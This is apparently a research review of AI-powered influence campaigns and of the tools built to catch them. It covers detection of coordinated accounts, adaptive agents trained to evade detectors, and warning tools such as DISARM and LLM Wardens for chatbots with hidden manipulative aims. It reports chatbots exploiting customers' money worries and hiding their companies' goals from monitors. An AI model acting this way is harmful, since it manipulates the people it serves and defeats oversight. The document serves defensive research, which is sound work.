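People in such studies have agreed to take part, and the researchers ask them to keep talking for a set number of exchanges. On a real feed, the persuader first has to get someone to reply. If a conversation moves belief by 10 points, but only one in 200 people who see the opening message stays long enough to have it, the average shift among everyone who saw the message is 0.05 points. Friends, opponents and news reports may also contradict a real campaign over the following days, whereas study participants hear one side and give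 a rating straight away.

This gap matters less for fraud. A swindler doesn't need a large average effect, because deceiving one person in 200 may be enough to make a profit. People who use a dating site or an AI companion are also already there to talk.

### Simulated crowds

Testing a covert campaign on a real community would be unethical, so some researchers simulate one. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated discussion among 200 people, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real Reddit user. The researchers added 80 AI agents that always argued against the majority view, a simple version of an AI swarm, and ran the discussion for 50 rounds. The table shows how many of the 200 held the agents' position at the end.

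| Topic | Position the agents argued for | Support without agents | Support with agents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

The change on feminism is equivalent to one simulated person. He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the consensus, which they describe as weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well, because without the agents 89.4% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism. It seems at least as likely that the language model is better at writing as a critic of capitalism than as an opponent of feminism, which would reflect its training rather than public opinion.

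The main reason for caution is that the people are simulated. Plain language models are poor stand-ins for real people and can be swayed by repetition alone, a weakness that eighty agents pushing the same position are likely to exploit. The simulation also infers each simulated person's belief from the stance of their posts, but people who fall silent or go along with others in public may not have changed their minds.

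The agents also made up an unusually large share of the participants, at 29%. A campaign might reach that share in the comments under a local news story, but is unlikely to do so across a whole platform. In a separate test with 50 simulated people, however, a single agent whose posts everyone could see raised opposition to abortion from 10.4% to 42.9%. If any finding from the simulation carries over to real platforms, it may be that the number of fake accounts matters less than how widely the platform shows their posts.

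He and colleagues also removed the agents partway through the debate on abortion. Opposition fell back to within a point of its usual level when they removed the agents after 10 rounds, but stayed 5.5 points above that level when they waited until after 30. They describe the second result as equivalent to leaving the agents in for all 50 rounds, although the same number of agents on the same topic produced a rise of 12.5 points in the main experiment. The exact numbers seem to vary a lot between runs. The general pattern would favour removing fake accounts early, but it needs testing on people before a platform relies on it.

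In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (September 2026), Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues simulated the persuasion of one person at a time. They created 3,309 targets, each based on one respondent to a large American survey. In a 30-turn conversation, another language model tried to make one of the target's beliefs more extreme. Both the persuader and the target were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Every five turns, the target reported how important the belief was, how it felt about people who disagreed, how much money and time it would give to the cause, and whether it would accept violence.

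The simulated targets became more extreme on every measure than those in neutral conversations, and the effect was larger for beliefs that had mattered to them from the start. Related beliefs also became more extreme, while an unrelated one changed little. Belief network models predict this spread, but experiments on people have mostly not found it, which is a reason to doubt that the simulation resembles people.

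The unimportant beliefs came from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches", yet the targets were more willing to go to war after an attempt to radicalise them about a belief from this list. It is hard to imagine a person responding that way, but a language model that follows the direction of a conversation might well do so.

Seckin and colleagues present their results as findings about AI agents, and interpreted that way, the results describe a real risk. More people now have software agents that know their preferences and act for them. A fraudster who can't persuade the owner might try to persuade the agent to reveal private information or make a payment. The simulated targets became more willing to give money, which is relevant here, although answering a questionnaire is not the same as transferring funds.

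### The dispute over real-world effects

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, separates the production of propaganda from its effect on people. Generative AI can increase the amount and quality of what a campaign produces, but it is still unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion. In one of DiResta's examples of production, Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Such a document may make an organisation more efficient without persuading anyone.

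Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, made a related argument in 2024. KQED quotes him as saying that operators can generate content with AI but still need a credible-seeming way to get it in front of people. OpenAI's report on the campaign against data centres likewise treats the campaign as important for what it revealed about the operators' aims, not because it appeared to have shifted public opinion.

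Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, is more worried. He told reporters in August 2025 that operators could now develop and deliver material with an efficiency, speed and scale "that we've never seen before". Axios reported that the US government was cutting back its work on exposing influence campaigns at the time.

The events of October 2026 strengthen this case in one respect. The fake journalists and the think tank found credible ways to reach an audience, and chatbots gave the Talarico video another way. Distribution is still difficult, but less so than it looked in 2024.

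The known cases may also be unrepresentative. An operator who runs an openly available model on private computers leaves no record with OpenAI, and a campaign that models individuals carefully may be among the hardest to notice. These gaps in detection are a reason to keep looking, but they aren't evidence that such campaigns exist, because the gaps would be there even if there were none.

A small effect can matter when an audience is large. If the Talarico video had changed the vote of one in a thousand people who saw it on its first day, that would be about 850 votes. The number at that rate would actually be lower, because many viewers presumably couldn't vote in Texas, and it would decide only an extremely close race. But a campaign that costs little can try the same thing in many races, and needs to change the result of only one.

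Neither side has compared the beliefs of people who saw a real campaign with those of similar people who didn't, both before the campaign and some weeks after. That comparison would settle the matter. Platforms are best placed to make it, since they know which accounts they later removed and who had seen those accounts' posts. Until someone does, defenders have better evidence that covert campaigns can place false stories than that they can change many people's minds about politics. There is less doubt about fraud, because victims' payments show that the deception worked.

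## Detecting covert campaigns across accounts

A single post from a covert campaign can look ordinary. In research that He and colleagues cite, people told AI writing from human writing with 50% to 52% accuracy, little or no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Investigators therefore look for groups of accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. They gather signals, link similar accounts, test whether the similarity could be chance, investigate the group, try to establish who runs it, and decide how to respond.

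### Linking similar accounts

Useful signals include links, hashtags, reposts, wording and posting times. Suppose 10,000 accounts are discussing a water shortage. Half of them have linked to the same news story. There are also some obscure web pages, each of which only 20 accounts have linked to. Five of the accounts have shared these links:

| Account | Links shared |
|---|---|
| A | News story, page 1, page 2 |
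| B | News story, page 1, page 2 |
| C | News story, page 2, page 3 |
| D | News story, page 4 |
| E | News story |

All five accounts shared the news story, but so did half of the other accounts. Sharing an obscure page is stronger evidence of coordination. A common method therefore gives each link a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. The news story gets a weight of 1.1 and each obscure page gets 6.2.

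The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. It is 0 if they shared no links and 1 if they shared the same links in the same proportions. A and B have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0.51 with C. No other pair is above 0.18. If an investigator connects every pair above 0.3, A, B and C form a cluster, while D and E stay unconnected.

Investigators can compare posting times in a similar way, by counting how often two accounts post within the same two minutes. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, relied on wording alone. They studied accounts on X that write mainly in Chinese but whose posts X had labelled as Japanese. They first removed emoji, links and spaces. The most common message appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of those matched exactly before the cleaning.

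The researchers counted a message as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 734,173 accounts posted such messages at least half the time. X has suspended 97% of these accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. This difference supports the method, although X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending accounts and may itself look for repeated messages. Most of the messages had nothing to do with politics. Crude copying is evidently still common, so simple detectors are worth running.

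### Testing whether the similarity is chance

Some accounts look alike only because they post a lot. Two people who each share hundreds of popular links will have many in common even if they have never heard of each other.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, test whether two accounts are more similar than chance would explain. They assign items to the accounts at random 100,000 times, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly constant, and measure the similarity each time. The p-value is roughly the share of draws in which the similarity is at least as high as the one observed.

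By chance alone, two accounts that have each used ten hashtags typically have a hashtag similarity of about 0.2, while two that have each used 500 typically have one above 0.9. In one Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, so chance would rarely produce that much overlap. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, so most random pairs of equally active accounts would have had more in common.

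The best version of the method multiplies the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, so that several weak signals can add up. It then multiplies the results across all the accounts that a given account overlaps with. Silva and colleagues tested it on nine operations that platforms had already exposed. The average AUC, the chance that a covert account ranks as more suspicious than an ordinary one, was 0.75. It ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, in which ordinary accounts tended to look more suspicious than covert ones. The method left out about half of the covert accounts because they had shared too little to compare.

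A low p-value for one pair proves little when many pairs are tested. Among 800,000 pairs of independent accounts, about 8,000 would have a p-value below 0.01 by chance. Silva and colleagues don't correct for this and use their scores only to rank accounts for closer inspection.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Covert accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are covert. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 covert accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the accounts it flags are covert. Bayes' rule gives the same result, with prior odds of 1 to 999 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 90 giving odds of about 0.09 that a flagged account is covert.

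Evidence about groups helps because it adds a second likelihood ratio. Suppose half of the covert accounts belong to a cluster that passes the chance test, compared with 1% of innocent accounts. If the platform acts only on flagged accounts in such clusters, it will act on 450 covert accounts and about 100 innocent ones. About 82% of these accounts are covert, but the platform now misses more than half of all covert accounts.

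This calculation assumes that innocent accounts in clusters are no more likely than other innocent accounts to set off the detector, but activists may well be more likely to. Members of a protest group often post the same link within the same hour because an organiser asked them to, and some will have opened an account for the purpose. If 1,000 real activists are both flagged and in clusters, the share of correct flags falls to about 29%. The chance test can't exclude them, because their similarity isn't a coincidence.

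*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) calculates how much innocent groups that resemble a campaign can limit a detector. It concerns people who copy an AI model by spreading their questions across many accounts, which can look like students doing the same homework. Suppose an innocent group that looks exactly like a campaign appears in one week out of five. If investigators accept a false alarm in only 1% of weeks, their chance of catching a real campaign in any given week is at most 0.01/0.2, or 5%. But if the campaign looks even slightly different from the innocent group, they can improve their chances by collecting evidence over several weeks.

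### What AI swarms change

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, first online June 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features.

- The agents keep lasting identities and remember earlier interactions.
- They coordinate towards shared goals but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies.
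- They need very little human oversight.
- They can operate on several platforms.

Varied content defeats detectors that look for copying. Suppose A, B and C made the same claim in different words, and each linked to two obscure pages that the others hadn't used. The similarity among them would fall below 0.02, lower than the similarity between D and E, and the cluster would disappear. Covert accounts with lasting identities are also harder to find by looking for new or empty profiles.

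In October 2026, a second paper found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. This was Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues' *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals mainly with Africa. The researchers expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first. They recommend measuring how swarm-like a campaign is along five dimensions:

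| Dimension | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Multiplicity | Several agents or personas, not just one source of content |
| Persistence | Accounts that keep the same persona, role and history over time |
| Coordination | Accounts that change their framing together or divide up tasks |
| Adaptation | Changes of message or tactics after corrections or removals |
| Collective agency | Agents that share information and reassign tasks with little human direction |

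They also describe four levels of capability. At the lowest level, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct coordinated personas. At the third, agents adapt their messages and targets with less supervision. At the highest, which is still speculative, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves. Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation with seven invented journalists, would probably be on the second level. AI-written posts published on a fixed schedule don't count as a swarm, however many there are.

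### Tests on AI-written campaigns

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, added fictional campaigns to real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote the campaign posts, in English and Russian, and mixed them with ordinary-looking posts. The researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign, which is rarely possible with real ones. They tested five kinds of detector:

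| Signal | Where it worked | AUC | Where it did worse | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts have no link | About chance |
| Posting times | Channels post within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Posts are spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded posts mention distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Claims are vague and name nobody | 0.74–0.80 |
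| Similar meaning | Each channel makes four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | Each makes one vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meanings worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It did much worse on quiet campaigns than the AUC suggests. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found an average of one campaign channel in one of the two quiet campaigns, and usually none in the other.

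To catch 80% of the channels in the harder of the two quiet campaigns, the detector had to flag about 17% of the ordinary channels. With ten campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, that means roughly 8 correct flags and 32 false ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. During the war between Iran and Israel, however, the detector based on similar words wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements are especially likely to be mistaken for a campaign.

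Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which language models ran all the channels. Every detector failed there, mainly because the ordinary channels sounded so alike. By the researchers' measure, they were about 40 times as similar in meaning as real Telegram channels. This is a problem for Schroeder and Cha's team, who recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms and suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave. The detectors' failure also suggests that campaigns will become harder to spot as more ordinary people write with AI.

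### Unseen campaigns and adaptive opponents

Most detectors are trained on campaigns that platforms have already removed. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that tests on randomly chosen accounts often overstate how well detectors perform, and recommends testing on later events and other platforms.

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested six published detectors on 20 Twitter campaigns from 2018 to 2021. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are covert with the share of covert accounts that are flagged. Guessing would score about 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.83 and 0.92 on the kinds of campaign they were trained on, but between 0.44 and 0.79 on campaigns by actors absent from their training data.

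The researchers then trained simulated covert accounts and a detector against each other. The accounts learned to change the emotion, type and timing of their posts, and the detector learned from their attempts. The final detector scored 0.81 on unseen actors. It missed 15% of the adaptive accounts, whereas a detector trained only on old campaigns missed 43%. When the researchers trained new accounts to evade the final detector, it missed 18% to 23% of them.

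The false-alarm rate was still 10%, which matters more on a real platform than in the tests, where half of the accounts were covert. On the platform with 1,000 covert accounts in a million, the same rates would give 850 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, so fewer than 1% of flags would be right. The real figure might be better, because the ordinary accounts in the tests posted about the same topics as the campaigns, which made them harder to distinguish from covert accounts than most ordinary accounts would be. Even so, a platform couldn't safely suspend accounts based on such a score.

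Simulated accounts trained only to gain engagement became easier to detect, because they learned the fast, emotional reposting that had exposed earlier campaigns. Some accounts trained both to gain engagement and to avoid detection improved at both. A campaign may therefore have to give up some reach to stay hidden, but not necessarily much.

### Detecting AI writing in different languages

Another approach is to look for AI-written text. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and trained detectors on the results. Their best detector of single posts had an AUC of 0.97 on their own data, but none of their detectors did better than 0.72 on posts by real AI-run accounts on Twitter.

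Averaging the scores of all an account's posts worked far better, raising the best AUC on the Twitter accounts to 0.99. With 20 posts per account, the AUC was already about 0.97. But these accounts were relatively easy to spot, because the people who collected them had looked for bots whose own posts revealed them as bots. The accounts also predate today's models.

The best detector's AUC on single posts was 0.98 in English but 0.73 in Chinese. *DetectRL-X* (2026) reports that methods based on statistical patterns in text do about 17% worse on complex languages such as Arabic, Russian and Chinese. A trained classifier still scored above 95% on these languages, but its overall score fell from 97% to 76% when it sorted texts into three categories instead of two.

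Language models and detectors both work less well in many African languages because data is scarce. A model may write clumsily enough to expose a fake persona, though a campaign can avoid this by hiring a local writer. A detector may miss coded language or flag innocent people. Schroeder and Lutscher's team therefore recommends separate tests for each language and dialect, with local speakers judging the results.

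Many people use AI to translate or polish their own posts, so AI writing is not proof of a covert campaign. Human writing can also come from one, because a front such as the Russian-run Social Research Center can employ honest writers.

### Investigating a suspicious group

A flag should start an investigation by a person. Language models can help but are not reliable enough to replace a human investigator. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta et al. (2026) used a fairly old model, Llama 3.1 70B, to find bots in a standard collection of Twitter accounts. Of the accounts it flagged, 83% were bots, but it found only 23% of the bots in the collection. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) cites their work as showing that people and models together do better than either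 alone.

Investigators also depend on what their employer can see:

| Investigator | Can see | Main weakness | Cost to anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Accounts, logins, posting times and private messages on some services | Fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue | Can often connect a pseudonym to a person |
| AI provider | Prompts and the model's replies | Sees nothing the operator does with another company's tools | Has to examine what users type in private |
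| Outside researcher | Public posts and any data the platform shares | Usually can't see logins or deleted posts | Combined data may identify people who post under pseudonyms |
| Government unit | Public posts, intelligence and reports from companies | May ignore the government's own campaigns | May expose or punish critics |

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. They also had it polish work reports that revealed their security precautions. Those platforms would see the logins, but probably not the reports.

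Most prompts are less revealing. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Operators also spread their work across several companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that also used other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube.

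Sharing leads helps fill these gaps. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation of a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI later passed further evidence to other companies and the authorities. However, sharing leads may also spread information about wrongly suspected users.

Researchers outside the companies have less data than the companies do. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, but access depends on the platforms complying. Since 2021, a French government unit called Viginum has looked for foreign interference in public online debate.

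### Attributing a campaign

Even good evidence that accounts are working together doesn't show who runs them, and similar behaviour is only weak evidence of a common sponsor. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) tests whether the timing and type of an account's posts can identify a particular operation. On Twitter, scores based on these patterns separated each operation's accounts from ordinary ones. But a score built for one operation could rank a different operation higher than its own target, and the ranking of accounts from Russia's Internet Research Agency changed on Reddit.

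Records of who gave the orders, such as the staffing reports in the Social Research Center case, are much stronger evidence. But there may not always be a person giving detailed orders. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. An investigator might then find out who launched the agents but find no instruction behind a particular message.

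### Acting on the evidence

Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors for automatic bans and that a person should review any punishment. While it investigates, a platform can take a milder step, such as limiting how widely it recommends a group's posts. If the platform turns out to be wrong, it can reverse that limit more easily than a public accusation.

Schroeder and Cha's team propose several other measures:

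- Platforms would monitor for coordination continuously, with public audits. They would tell users promptly when they flag an account and provide a way to correct mistakes.
- Optional "AI shields" would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. A swarm could abuse such a system by filing false reports against its opponents.
- Platforms would stop paying for content that swarms spread, and would ignore fake engagement when ranking posts.
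- An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, would pool evidence and publish verified reports.
- Clearly labelled defensive agents would answer a campaign with accurate information. The researchers consider this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use such agents against its critics.

These measures are meant to make covert campaigns more expensive and more likely to be caught, but they are not expected to stop every campaign. Requiring platforms to act creates a risk that a government could enforce the rules selectively. Platforms that act can also face retaliation. When Facebook suspended accounts linked to Uganda's government around the 2021 election, the authorities blocked access to Facebook.

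### Proof of personhood and provenance marks

A platform could ask users for proof of personhood instead of searching for fake accounts. This proof shows that someone is a unique human being, ideally without revealing their name. World ID, for example, uses an iris scan. If each person can get only one credential, an operator who wants 1,000 accounts has to borrow, buy or steal 1,000 credentials.

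That would make a swarm more expensive, but a real person can still hand an account over to an AI, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Some schemes also require official identification, which millions of people online don't have. The check doesn't reveal who is paying, so the honest staff of the Social Research Center would all have passed it.

How much verification reduces anonymity depends on who keeps the records. In Egypt, opponents of the government protected themselves by using accounts without personal information and deleting posts that called for protests. Schroeder and Lutscher's team recommend letting verified people post under pseudonyms, with repeated checks to catch hijacked accounts and strong legal protection against unmasking. Users would still depend on the organisation that can link their pseudonyms to them to keep that information secure, and legal protection is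 weakest where the government is the threat.

Provenance marks apply to content instead of accounts. One kind is a signed record, such as Content Credentials, which is attached to a file and identifies the camera or program that produced it. Another is a watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output. Both can help trace an image or video, but a screenshot can remove a signed record, and editing or paraphrasing can weaken a watermark. Someone who runs an open model can often leave the watermark out. Investigators therefore can't conclude that a person made something because it lacks a mark, or that it is deceptive because it has one.

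An AI watermark does not have to identify the user, but a signed record can include a name, a time or a place. These details could help a news agency prove that its photograph is genuine, but they could also endanger a witness who films police violence. The witness needs to be able to remove them before publishing, even though this makes the video harder to verify.

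## Detecting hidden steering in a conversation and warning the user

Comparing accounts does not help someone who is getting advice from a single chatbot with a hidden aim. To protect this person, a tool has to read the conversation as it happens and warn them in time.

A tool for detecting hidden steering could look for manipulative language or predict how far the person's belief will move, but these are different tasks. A clumsy attempt to frighten someone may not change their mind, while a doctor's honest explanation may move a belief by 40 points. A tool that gave a warning whenever it expected a large shift would also warn patients about honest explanations like this one.

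### The PUPPET experiment

Shen and colleagues tested both tasks on the same conversations. Their framework, PUPPET, separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. They identify manipulation by how hidden the influence is, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it is tailored to the person. The framework lists 17 tactics in three families: emotional ones such as guilt and flattery, tricks of attention such as false scarcity, and social ones such as appeals to authority. They judge whether the influence is wrong by who benefits, how vulnerable the person is and how easily that person could reverse the decision.

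The researchers recruited 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again.

GPT-4o had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it, a hidden beneficial aim, or the role of a neutral adviser. It played each part with and without a profile of the user, which made six conditions. When it had a hidden aim, it could also choose its tactics. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief.

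Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from earlier research on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no relation to how much people's beliefs changed, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness rather than a measure of manipulation, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, which most of them were designed to do.

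Asking models to predict the shift directly worked better. Four models saw the whole conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second.

| Model | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | Average error without profile (points) | Overall tendency without profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 | 14.3 | 1.3 points too low |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 | 16.6 | 2.8 points too high |
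| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 | 15.9 | 2.1 points too high |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 15.6 | Almost none |

Knowing the person's age, income, personality and values clearly improved only DeepSeek's predictions. Only GPT-4o clearly did better than a simple rule that predicts nobody will change their mind. That rule has an average error of 15.7 points, because people moved by that much on average in one direction or the other. Newer models might do better, but a warning tool would also have a harder task, because it has to make its prediction before the conversation ends.

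### Why an average says little about one person

With downward shifts counted as negative, the average shift in the PUPPET study was only about 3.3 points, judging by the effect size that Shen and colleagues report. The standard deviation, which measures how much people's shifts varied, was about 22 points. If the shifts followed a bell curve, about 23% of people would have moved up by more than 20 points and 15% down by more than 20, though the real distribution has more people near zero. The low average partly reflects the design, since some advisers had harmful aims, some beneficial ones and some none.

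GPT-4o's predictions narrow this range only a little. If a tool used them to pick the fifth of users who would move furthest towards a claim, about 41% of its picks would be right on the same bell-curve assumption, compared with 20% for random picks. A warning that "this conversation will change your mind" would often be wrong. A tool has a better chance of accurately describing what the adviser is doing, and it can let the user decide how to interpret it.

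### Showing people the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents DISARM, a chat window that points out manipulation during the conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupts the user to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply. From then on, it tags each reply that contains an emotional, cognitive or social tactic with that type. If the user clicks on a tagged reply, DISARM highlights the relevant words, names the tactic, and explains how it might influence the user and what hidden aim it may serve. It also summarises the whole conversation, giving the share of replies that used a tactic and explaining what a healthier assistant would have done.

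The researchers first tried a more detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat. The 12 people who tested it rarely used it and found it overwhelming, so the researchers replaced it with the summary, which users can open when they want.

In the main trial, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, and 238 of them had DISARM. Those with DISARM moved an average of 3.30 points towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.30 points for those without it. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was about 12 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 16).

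People still varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 25 without warnings and 23 with them. If the shifts followed a bell curve, the warnings would have cut the share of people who moved more than 20 points towards the chatbot's aim from about 43% to 23%. That is a large benefit, but many people would still have moved a long way despite the warnings.

The warnings also lowered people's belief in the chatbot's good intentions, from an average of 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Willingness to act on its advice fell less, from 4.2 to 3.2, so some people may follow advice from a source they distrust.

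### How people pushed back

The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from the people who had DISARM. A message could belong to more than one category.

| Response | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | Thanking the chatbot and carrying on |
| Arguing with the content | 28.4% | Asking for sources, or explaining why the advice doesn't fit |
| Changing how the chatbot answers | 24.0% | Asking for other options, or refusing a suggestion |
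| Expressing emotion or disbelief | 7.0% | Saying that the advice is worrying |
| Challenging its motives | 4.6% | Asking whether it is being manipulative |

Even with a tool that named the hidden aim, people argued with the advice about six times as often as they challenged the motive behind it. One typical request was "could you stop pushing the paid apps". The count includes messages from before the first warning, so it probably understates how much people resisted afterwards.

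People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). This doesn't show that arguing back is protective, because people who are hard to persuade may also argue more. The researchers suggest that the interface could offer ways to respond, such as a button that asks for the other side, and a clear way to leave. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the trial couldn't show whether warnings would have made them stop sooner.

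### Why an unknown chatbot would be harder

Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to choose a tactic and an aim, and DISARM read those choices instead of having to detect them. The researchers chose this design to test the warnings separately from the accuracy of a detector. But a company that secretly steers its customers is unlikely to share its chatbot's tactics and aims.

The researchers also tried to identify tactics and aims from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels barely matched theirs, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11. If DISARM had relied on that model, many of its explanations would have been wrong.

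The trial also tested the warnings only with a manipulative chatbot, so a tool that told users to distrust everything might have done just as well. Such a tool would be useless in practice because it would turn people against good advice too. The results show a hint of this problem. By the end, people who had seen the warnings were less inclined to think that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart, while the other group's view had hardly changed.

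Participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the protection lasted. People may remember the advice after they have forgotten the warning. Some participants may also have guessed what the study was about and reported a smaller change than they felt. A follow-up a few weeks later, without DISARM on the screen, would help with both problems.

### Detecting a push from the text alone

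Detecting steering from text works better when the question is narrower. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service chatbots that push an option by using something the customer has revealed. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without instructions to promote the voucher, the chatbot recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote it, the chatbot gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

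The researchers built 540 such choices and recorded which option each of 15 models recommended. They then told each model to promote the other option. Fourteen did so, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money worries. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the other option, which suggests that developers can prevent some of this behaviour themselves.

Detectors trained on these replies distinguished exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy, or 83% when they were also given the customer's message. Language models without this training reached at most 62%, and guessing would give 50%. The customer's message matters because the same sentence can be exploitative in one conversation and harmless in another.

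The detectors were weakest when customers had disclosed a vulnerability, which is when customers most need them. On models absent from the training data, they missed 14% to 30% of exploitative pushes in these cases, but only 3% to 10% when the customer had said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a kind reply to a worried customer uses many of the same words as a manipulative one. Accuracy also fell when customers had a type of problem that wasn't in the training data.

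It was much harder to tell whether the company had ordered the push. When the company instructed the chatbot to hide the goal, detectors trained only on open pushes had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.61, close to guessing. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the AUC on unfamiliar models to 0.84, but a new way of hiding the goal would probably lower it again.

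A warning should be limited to what the tool can detect in the text, such as "This reply uses your money worries as a reason to buy," which the user can check by rereading the reply. The text usually doesn't provide enough evidence for a warning like "This company is manipulating you."

Jiang and colleagues tested single replies in English and measured what the chatbots wrote, not whether customers believed it.

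### Warnings when some advisers are honest

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings under conditions closer to real use. Its "warden" is a second language model that reads the conversation and sends the user private notes. It can't see the adviser's instructions or private reasoning, and it can't block a reply.

In their study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to share, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. Two of each person's four advisers were honest, and the other two had a hidden goal. The advisers with a hidden goal got their way 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adviser. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, and could have been due to chance.

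The warden also made people less likely to reach the right decision when the adviser was honest, by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring task, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated honest advice about expected returns as suspicious, which encouraged some cautious users to choose a worse fund. The harm was less clear in the file-sharing task, where people typically offered the honest adviser a few specific files instead of a whole folder.

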